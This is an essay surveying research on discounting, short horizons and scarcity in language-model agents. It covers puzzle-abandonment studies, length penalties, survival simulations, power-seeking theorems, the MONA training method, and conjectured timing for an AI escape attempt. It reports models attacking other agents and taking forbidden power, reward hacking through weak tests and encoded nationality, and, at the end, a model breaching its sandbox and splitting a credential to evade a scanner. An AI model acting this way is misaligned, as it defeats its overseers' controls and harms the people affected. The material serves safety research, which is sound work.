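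With no deadline, both versions of the model chose the larger, later sum at least 96% of the time. With a two-year deadline, the original version chose that sum 82% of the time, although it would arrive too late. The later version chose it 50% of the time, but its answer changed in every case when the researchers swapped the options. The additional training seems to have changed how the model handled deadlines but not its default preference for the larger sum. Both versions had already had assistant training, so the comparison can't show where that preference came from.

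Fine-tuning can give a model a chosen risk preference, which is related to time preference but distinct from it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to choose as if they subtracted a penalty β for each unit of risk from an option's average payoff. The β estimated from the trained model's choices was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The researchers trained the preference directly through choices between options, so this doesn't show that a risky or impoverished training environment would produce it as a side effect.

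### From answers to actions

A model that recommends waiting for $105 may still cut a long task short when it acts. In Fish and colleagues' patience questions, the model answers once on a user's behalf, and nobody receives a reward. They leave open whether the interest rates from these questions carry over to other settings, though they found some evidence that results from another of their tests, on efficiency versus equality, matched differences in political bias between companies' models.

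## Do language-model agents turn short-sighted when tokens, money or survival run short?

A language-model agent that stops halfway through a long job may be discounting, or giving too little weight to the finished result. It might also have misjudged how much of its budget is left and concluded that it can't finish. Shortage can also push an agent to break a rule, but this can be far-sighted if the agent does it to secure a later benefit. Such pressure could instil a habit only if it occurs during training.

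### Giving up on a puzzle

Context anxiety is a model's tendency to stop early or shorten its work because it wrongly believes it is about to reach the limit on how many tokens it can write in one reply. The term comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and describes behaviour rather than a feeling. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 12 take 4,095. The models had to write out every move, so the researchers knew in advance how long a full answer would be.

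The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks. Another language model read the reasoning behind each answer and flagged any remark that the solution would be too long to write out. If a model made such a remark and abandoned the puzzle, the researchers counted the failure as giving up.

| Model | Share of failures from giving up | Solved with 7 disks | Solved with 10 disks |
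| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 74% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 83% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 52% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave up but solved the fewest puzzles, so persistence alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour led Cognition to coin the term, also rarely gave up here.

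The models were sometimes right to give up. A Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move, so the 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, but the Claude models could write only 64,000. (The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, so one of these figures must be wrong.) DeepSeek R1 would need about 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens for the same solution, which leaves little room for reasoning. Every model had ample room for the 10-disk solution, which takes about 26,000 tokens for a Claude model and 13,000 for the others.

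Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. After each answer, they showed the model its solution and asked how many tokens it had taken to write. Models that had expressed concern about length overestimated by 24%, while the rest underestimated by 19%.

An error of 24% seems too small to explain much of the giving up, though. It would turn DeepSeek R1's 13,000 tokens for a 10-disk solution into about 16,000, still far below 60,000. Perhaps the errors were much larger before the model started writing, when nobody asked it for an estimate. The model may instead have been wrong about its limit, not the length of the solution. It may also have learned to avoid very long replies.

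For the same model and puzzle size, answers flagged as expressing worry were 15 percentage points less accurate. This is partly true by definition, because a model that gives up fails. Correct answers that were flagged were about 2,300 tokens longer than usual on the puzzles, but shorter on a second task, finding the shortest path across a grid. A panel of models did the flagging. Using three human readers as the standard, the panel flagged 21% of the answers it should have passed and missed 20% of those it should have flagged.

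To see whether training could remove the habit, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that reached correct solutions and contained no worry about length. They trained it on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number.

| Disks | Worried, before | Worried, after | Solved, before | Solved, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
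| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Worried reasoning fell by more than half on puzzles with 3 and 5 disks, and by 46% on those with 7. Accuracy rose only slightly. Out of 30 puzzles per size, the model solved two more with 5 disks and one more with 7. It also solved 9 of 30 small grids, up from 1, although it had never trained on them. Most of that gain probably came from practice on correct reasoning, because a control model trained on all correct reasoning, worried or not, solved 7. But the control solved only 14 of the 5-disk puzzles, while the model trained without worried examples solved 25.

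So a little training can weaken the habit. Evidence from newer models may help explain how models learned it.

### Clearing the context early

An agent's context, the text it can take into account at once, fills up with its own actions and the documents it reads. Compaction replaces part of that text with a summary. The surrounding software usually does this when the context is nearly full. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) instead let four models decide when to compact, with budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models answered 90 questions about US government finances from a large set of documents and entered 22 machine-learning competitions.

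In the main version, the prompt included an instruction to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full, and most models first compacted at about that point. Without that instruction, several compacted much sooner. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from 84% full to 29% full. With a budget of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40%. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it compacted at a median of 16% full. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

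Early compaction can be reasonable, since models often work worse with a long, cluttered context, and shorter contexts cost less. At a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context and scored slightly higher than when the software did. But with at least 128,000 tokens and no instruction about when to compact, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than when the software compacted for them, a difference of roughly seven answers on 90 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

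Compacting early is a milder failure than giving up, because the agent still carries on with its task. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to stopping prematurely in another test, where it usually handed in its answer when the software warned it that its 64,000-token context was nearly full. The other models mostly compacted and continued.

Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may have taught some models to save tokens even when they have plenty. They give the example of Kimi K3, which was trained using reinforcement learning with a penalty for overly long runs. Devoto and colleagues did not test this idea, and they say they don't know how the four models were trained. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted even earlier than Kimi K3 at the same budget, and they cite no such penalty for it. A single instruction also moved Kimi K3 from 29% to 84%, so if a penalty did teach it to save tokens, it learned something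 closer to a default than to a fixed preference.

### What a length penalty rewards

Length penalties are the clearest case of token scarcity during training. Reasoning models tend to write more and more as reinforcement learning proceeds, and much of the extra text doesn't help, so developers subtract something from the reward for long answers. In the simplest version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer of l tokens earns

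1 − cl

where c is a small constant, and a wrong answer earns 0. When cl is small, 1 − cl is almost equal to (1−c)ˡ. The penalty therefore works like a discount factor of 1−c per token on the reward for a correct answer. With c = 0.0001, an answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.90, and discounting by 0.9999 per token would give 0.905. The effective horizon is 10,000 tokens. Unlike a limit in a prompt, this puts discounting into the training objective itself.

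The penalty can encourage a model to give up, depending on whether it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model can answer at once or think for 1,000 tokens first, and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. Thinking raises its chance of being right from 30% to 60% on a medium problem and from 1% to 6% on a hard one.

| Choice | Expected reward, medium problem | Expected reward, hard problem |
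| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Think, if only correct answers pay the penalty | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Think, if every answer pays it | 0.50 | −0.04 |

If every answer earns a reward, the model should give up on the hard problem and keep thinking about the medium one. If only correct answers do, it should think about both.

A harsh enough penalty for exceeding a length limit has a similar effect. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length. If a model near the limit had a 20% chance of finishing correctly in time and a 40% chance of running over, its expected reward for continuing would be −0.2, so it would do better to stop and submit a wrong answer. If running over scored 0, the expected reward for continuing would be 0.2.

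### Do penalties cause premature stopping?

Mild penalties seem to remove mostly wasted work, while strong ones also remove work the model needs. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) shows both effects in an agent that searches for images step by step. Without a step penalty, the agent's searches grew longer during training and used up their budget more often. A penalty of 0.02 per step shortened them at about the same accuracy. A penalty of 0.05, which cancels half the reward for a correct answer after ten steps, shortened them further but made the agent less accurate.

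Hard limits can work the same way. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes an earlier method, ThinkPrune, that cut off answers above a maximum length and lowered that maximum in stages. Truncated answers usually received no reward. The models learned to reason more briefly with little loss of accuracy, perhaps because the gradual schedule gave them time to adapt. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a small model trained under the tightest of several token budgets solved 86.6% of one set of maths problems and 61.1% of a harder set. With a looser budget of 6,144 tokens, it solved 88.8% and 63.4%.

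*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers are shorter than the model needs. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes training runs in which the penalty came to dominate the reward and accuracy gradually fell.

The damage also depends on the problem. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model answered correctly between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the average length of the model's correct answers and fell when reasoning was much shorter or longer. The paper also found that simple rewards for length could backfire and produce longer answers or endless repetition.

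*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* also has some evidence on whether the habit carries over to other tasks. After training with a length penalty on GSM8K, a set of easy maths problems, its models mostly skipped the separate thinking stage on those problems but still used it on difficult ones. They had learned to be brief where it was safe, rather than to prefer finishing soon in general.

Many developers now limit the length penalty so that it doesn't discourage effort on hard problems. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that apply only under certain conditions and one that varies with the model's accuracy. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a method that reduces reward for length only on successful attempts. The method also sets a minimum success rate for each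 problem, apparently to spare the hardest ones. The report states that the penalty improved performance on new tasks.

*Long-MDR* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach for a research agent. The agent loses reward for idling, looping or reaching the cap only when it fails, so that a successful agent can finish early or continue as needed.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, applied the idea of rewarding only successful economy to agents that edit their own context. They warn that a direct reward for removing text could lead an agent to throw away information it needs. Instead, they compared the computing cost C of each successful run with the average cost C̄ of the successful runs on the same task, and added credit in proportion to

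(C̄ − C) / C̄

If two runs succeed at costs of 80 and 120, the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. A failed run gets no credit for its low cost. After training, a 9-billion-parameter model answered 42.5% of the questions in a web-research test, up from 28.8%, and used 12% less computation.

Pressure to save tokens therefore makes an agent stop too soon when the penalty is large compared with the reward for success, or when failing with few tokens scores better than trying, but not necessarily otherwise. The conjecture about Kimi K3 remains unresolved, but it would be easy to test on an open model. Researchers could train two copies on the same tasks, one with a length penalty and one without, then give both plenty of room and no timing instruction. If the penalty is responsible, only the copy trained with it should compact early or give up on long puzzles.

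### Settling for the best option so far

A short-sighted language model should explore too little, just as an impatient agent stays with the safe lever. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with text versions of the bandit problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model pressed one of 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Each button gave a random reward that varied around its own average, and the prompt included an instruction to maximise total reward.

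The experiments used three sizes of Gemma2, a family of open models from Google. With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried only 40% of them, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. After about ten rounds, the models mostly stopped trying new buttons and kept pressing whichever had given the best rewards. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave poor rewards.

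In a further test, the researchers asked the largest model to apply the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often. The model correctly worked out which button the rule recommended 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed the best button it had already tried in 58% of cases and the recommended one in 21%.

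Discounting doesn't explain this well. A model that had judged the later benefit too small would have no reason to work out the correct button and then press a different one. The prompt also didn't penalize delay. Schmied and colleagues call the problem a gap between knowing and doing. Another of their experiments supports this. When they made the models try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as the rule. It could use information about the buttons but tried too few of them on its own to collect it.

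A greedy policy can also be the right one when there are few rounds. With 20 buttons, the rule spends the first 20 of its 50 rounds trying each one, and the two larger models earned more than it did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rounds. All their experiments used 50 rounds, so they can't show whether the models explore more when they have more rounds to benefit from it, as a far-sighted agent should.

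Reinforcement learning made the smallest model less greedy. The researchers trained it on its own reasoning, with the bandit's payoffs as reward. The share of buttons it tried fell during the first 10,000 updates, then rose, and ended about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model pressed an untried button raised the share from about 50% to 70%. The model receives this bonus immediately, so even a learner that ignored the future would explore to collect it.

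The length of the model's reasoning mattered here too. Most runs limited the model to 256 tokens per round, and the prompt asked it to keep its reasoning short. Training with a lower limit gave poor results. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 brought the smallest model up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. A shortage of tokens during training led to worse decisions, probably because the model couldn't work out what to do, not because it came to value later rewards less.

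*When Greedy Wins* (2025) is more pessimistic about training. Its models learned from examples or by reinforcement learning, earned more than before, and coped with runs six times as long as those in training, but the paper describes their learned policies as "short-sighted, exploitative". It attributes this to the training data, in which useful exploration is rare and the model mostly sees the benefit of pressing a good button again. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since Gemma2 explored very little to begin with, went through a greedier phase early in training, and still left about half of the ten buttons untried at the end.

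### When an agent runs out of energy

Some simulations give language models a resource that they must keep above zero. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where each step uses energy and an agent dies when it runs out. Agents can collect energy, share it, use it to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but does not tell the agents to survive.

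In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. Standing still used 1 unit per step, so each could last about 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy to the other agent in 83% of trials.

An attacker that takes 20 units roughly doubles the time it has left. The attack is brutal but not short-sighted, since its benefit lies entirely in later steps. It also isn't the kind of gamble an agent in the survival-bandit model should make in its last rounds, because the prompt describes killing a neighbour as a reliable way to gain energy. The prompt listed attacking as an option, so the agents broke no stated rule.

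When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's attacks without the added sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The model may instead be writing desperate acts because they fit a desperate scene.

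These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The paper reports no matching two-agent trials with plentiful energy, so it's hard to tell how much of the violence was due to scarcity. In a larger simulation with energy to collect, GPT-4o shared often but still attacked occasionally.

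A second experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. The prompt instructed the agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models complied every time when the path was safe. When the path led through poison, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

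Masumori and Ikegami treat the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon". The fully compliant models advanced an average of 6.7 squares, about half as far as when the path was safe, so they probably died before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that held back did no worse at the task, and they may have foreseen the outcome better than those that walked on.

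### A forbidden supply of power

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) added an explicit rule against taking power from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. Their prompt described doing so as a major ethical violation. In the simulation, four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give power to one another, or break the rule and take 10 units from the grid. In the two easier settings, every agent starts with enough power to survive. In the hardest, all four survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery.

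Five of the eleven models changed their use of the grid significantly as power became scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 20 times per run when power was plentiful and 31 times when it was scarce. A version of DeepSeek R1 went from 18 uses to 21. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it in any setting.

The need for power explains very little of this. Even in the hardest setting, the four agents were only 10 units short in total, which a single use of the grid would cover if they shared. Qwen's agents took about 310 units. They also broke the rule around 20 times per run when they needed no extra power. Scarcity made an existing tendency worse, but for most of the models it made no significant difference.

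Hoarding far more power than an agent can use in 13 turns doesn't look like impatience either. In the runs that Mohammadi and Yavari describe in detail, the agents emptied the shared battery within two turns and then turned to the grid. Patient agents can also drain a shared supply when they expect others to take whatever they leave, as with the growing pile and the apple trees. About half of the agents that obeyed the rule died. Sharing power would have saved them all, but the agents almost never did it.

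The agents behaved very differently when the researchers added feedback. After an agent used the grid, they added a statement to its next prompt that it felt guilty, and after it helped another agent, they added one that it felt satisfied. In the hardest setting, this cut Qwen's use of the grid from 31 times per run to about 7, and adding a record of past guilt cut it to about 4. When the same statements were in the prompt from the start, Qwen still used the grid about 21 times. Some agents then planned ahead to do wrong, taking the power first and making up for it later.

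### Training pressure and prompt pressure

Only some of these experiments applied pressure during training, and those that did mostly changed how long a model reasons. The survival simulations used models that were already trained, so they show only how those models respond to a description of hardship.

| Pressure | Where it acted | What happened | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
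| Long puzzles (Igbinedion and colleagues) | The task in the prompt | Some models gave up too early | Miscalibration about length or limits |
| Context budgets (Devoto and colleagues) | The prompt, perhaps also earlier training | Some models compacted early | Miscalibration or a learned habit of saving tokens |
| Length penalties | Training | Shorter answers, and lower accuracy when the penalty was strong | Discounting built into the reward |
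| Small token allowance in bandit tasks (Schmied and colleagues) | Training | Worse choices | Too little room to reason |
| Energy shortage (Masumori and Ikegami) | The prompt | Attacks by three of eight models | Self-preservation or playing a role |
| Power shortage (Mohammadi and Yavari) | The prompt | More use of the forbidden grid by some models | Rule-breaking and hoarding |

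## Is a short-sighted agent safer?

Some safety researchers would welcome a short horizon even if it made agents less capable. Disabling an off switch, or earning an overseer's trust in order to abuse it, means giving up some reward now for more later, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards has less reason to do either. It also has less reason to keep a promise or to avoid damage that appears later.

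### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked when gaining power over its surroundings helps an agent whatever its goal. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the return of the best policy for a given reward function, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step.

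Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or walk along a corridor to a junction and settle in any of n final states. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and a junction with three exits has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. Neither figure depends on γ, but the best choice does. If the corridor takes k steps, the share of reward functions for which the agent should avoid shutdown is

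(1−γᵏ)/2 + γᵏ · n/(n+1)

| γ | 3 exits, 1 step away | 99 exits, 1 step away | 99 exits, 10 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 94% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 75% | 99% | 99% |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next two states, which are equally likely to have the higher reward. At γ = 1 only the final state matters, so the corridor's length makes no difference.

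Turner and colleagues' general results follow a similar pattern. When rewards are spread evenly over states, there is no tendency either way at γ = 0. For values between 0 and 1, they prove that most reward functions favour the route with more options, but only if that route contains a copy of everything the other route offers, which is true in few environments. At γ = 1 a much looser condition is enough, and many environments in which the agent can be shut down meet it. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a forum post, cites an earlier result that most such agents should prevent a shutdown, however complicated that is. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies tend to gather resources.

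This part of the case for short horizons therefore rests on theorems that describe only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, so counting over all possible reward functions doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

However, the table also shows that even an agent with γ = 0.5 should avoid shutdown for three quarters of reward functions when 99 exits are one step away. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that develops the same theory, notes that greedier policies might tend to accumulate short-term power. A low γ discourages long-term efforts to gain power much more than quick ones.

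### Deceiving now to benefit later

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests viewing deception as giving up reward now for reward later, which an agent with γ = 0 would never do. In one of its examples, such an agent, rewarded for imitating a person, would not give that person a simple plan just to make them easier to imitate afterwards.

A low but nonzero γ gives weaker protection. Suppose hiding its aims lowers an agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 100 once its developers stop watching. An agent with γ = 0.9 should hide them if the wait is at most 43 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 if it is at most 458. A larger gain would justify a longer wait. Only a horizon that gives later rewards no weight removes the incentive for gains of any size.

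This argument is conjecture. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking but couldn't distinguish a model that seeks immediate reward from one that behaves the same way to serve a later goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* also raises two objections. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed might deceive in case the benefit is available immediately. Some deception also brings immediate reward. An agent rewarded for approval has a reason to manipulate whoever gives the approval, and the post's extreme example is an agent that alters its overseer's brain chemistry.

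### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to get the safety benefit of a short horizon without producing an agent that can't plan. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward rᴵ and an overseer's approval rᴬ, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

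r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ

The agent learns to maximise this sum one step at a time, as if γ were 0. It can still learn a long plan, but only from steps that looked useful to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps, which work only together, to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step MONA gives the agent an incentive to influence the current state and its two current rewards, but no later state or reward. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to influence later states and rewards too. Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to fool the overseer about the current step.

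They compared the two methods in three environments and gave both the same rewards for each step.

In the programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that a poor program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

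In the loan environment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio, and that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score did not, and it was about as high as a model could reach without using nationality.

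The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent can earn double by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. A one-step horizon prevented this hack, and longer horizons made it more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack.

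These experiments are good evidence that shortening the training horizon can remove one kind of cheating. However, the researchers designed all three environments to allow a multi-step hack, and each run in the two language-model environments lasts only two steps.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's safety depends heavily on how approval is determined. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the decision. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it soon learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model. Scoring actions by their actual results restores the incentive that the short horizon removed.

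A theorem in the paper supports the same conclusion. It shows that if the approval equals the value that the best long-horizon policy would achieve from the next state, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the whole run. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that the method can perform well. But if the reward is flawed and the best policy under it is a hack, an agent trained on approval calculated from that policy would learn the hack even at γ = 0. In Camera Dropbox, they calculated the approval from a policy that behaved as intended.

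MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within one.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so an agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can at least match an expert whose judgement supplies the approval, but they expect ordinary training to score higher on measured reward. They don't recommend the method for the systems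 of 2025, whose mistakes developers could still usually detect and correct.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that environment's perfect approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the chances that a step belonged to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
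| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data released with the original study. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The agent mostly failed at the task, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The run shows how much harder MONA is to use without a perfect overseer, but it is weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe after full training.

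### Harms that arrive late

The simplest argument against short horizons is that, by definition, heavier discounting gives less weight to later harms. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 counts a harm of 1,000 a hundred steps away as 366. An agent with γ = 0.9 counts it as 0.027, so causing the harm for an immediate gain of 0.03 would raise its discounted return.

A longer horizon helps here only if the reward includes the harm. If the designer left damage to other people out of the reward, a patient agent has no more reason to avoid it than an impatient one. Under MONA, the overseer can withhold approval from a step that looks harmful, which protects against the harms the overseer foresees.

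Shortening the horizon partway can also make things worse. At the hazard fork, only agents with an intermediate γ take the 50 and suffer the loss that follows. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that optimises one step ahead gets 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They use it to explain why they can't prove that a shorter horizon is always safer. A short-sighted agent might also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to be rewarded on its own, though they consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning.

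A related danger is that an agent will gamble when others bear the losses, as the assistant with a capped loss did in its last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that an agent managing a company's money could do the same and leave the people it works for with the debts.

This argument rests on theorems, not on experiments with trained agents. One reply is that the cap on losses causes the gamble, and a short horizon only removes a reason to resist it. If the designer penalized the assistant for the full loss, it would choose the moderate answer even in the last round.

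### Threats and promises

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with a low γ defects because it gives too little weight to later punishment. Anyone who tried to control a short-sighted agent by threatening to switch it off would face the same problem.

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs. If it is shut down after the present step, it loses future reward worth γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. If breaking a rule brings a single gain of 20, the agent with γ = 0.9 should break it even if shutdown is certain to follow, while the agent with γ = 0.99 should obey. Promised rewards also influence the short-sighted agent less. A reward of 50 offered for good behaviour now, but delivered in fifty steps, is worth 0.26 to the short-sighted agent and about 30 to the patient one.

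But γ/(1−γ) is also the most reward that each agent should give up to prevent its own shutdown. Shortening the horizon therefore weakens the threat of shutdown as a deterrent, but it also gives the agent less reason to resist being switched off. Which effect matters more depends on whether the designer relies on that threat or only on being able to switch the agent off. Relying on the ability to switch it off seems safer, because a threat works only on an agent that believes it will be caught.

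The mathematics again describes agents that choose optimally. Some researchers also reply that they want agents to be bad at keeping agreements. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests a form of causal reasoning that would lead an agent to defect against copies of itself and break any bargain with its past or future versions. Such an agent would be bad at conspiring, though it also couldn't be trusted to keep a promise.

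Farquhar and colleagues tried to test whether a short training horizon discourages collusion. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid up to their limits. Agents trained with either method ended up bidding up to their limits. During ordinary training they experimented with collusion, and some signalled their limits through opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01, but no arrangement lasted. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents over long runs and call the results inconclusive.

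### An agent that expects to be replaced

A short future could also make a hostile agent act sooner. This argument is conjecture, but the rule for when to stop waiting makes it precise. Suppose an agent aims to escape its developers' control. Its chance of success is 10% now and grows by 3% of its current value each step as it learns about its surroundings. If the agent doesn't discount, it should wait when its chance of being replaced at each step is 1%, but try at once when that chance is 5%. An agent with γ = 0.95 and no risk of replacement should also try at once, if escape is worth attempting at all.

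That condition matters because a short horizon also lowers the value of what the agent would gain by escaping. An agent with γ = 0 would try to escape only if doing so brought an immediate reward.

An early attempt may also be better for the developers than a late one. In the example, the early attempt fails nine times in ten, and a failure warns them while the agent is still weak. A patient agent would give no warning and would wait until its chances were better. The early attempt is less reassuring if its failure can itself do serious damage, or if developers respond by correcting only the behaviour they saw.

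### Why developers want long horizons

Even if a short horizon makes an agent safer, it conflicts with what developers are trying to sell. A customer who gives an agent a week-long task wants it to accept early losses for later gains, recover from setbacks and finish.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both the attraction and the danger of such models. A model that the company built to work alone for very long periods disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model also kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped.

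In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task, so their lack of persistence had been an unintended safeguard.

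In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them again when the program ran. Farquhar and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which an agent learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner won't recognise it. They argued that MONA wouldn't teach this, because compression wouldn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. It is less clear that MONA would have stopped OpenAI's model, which openly described its plan as a way round the scanner and may have worked it out during the task instead of learning it in training.

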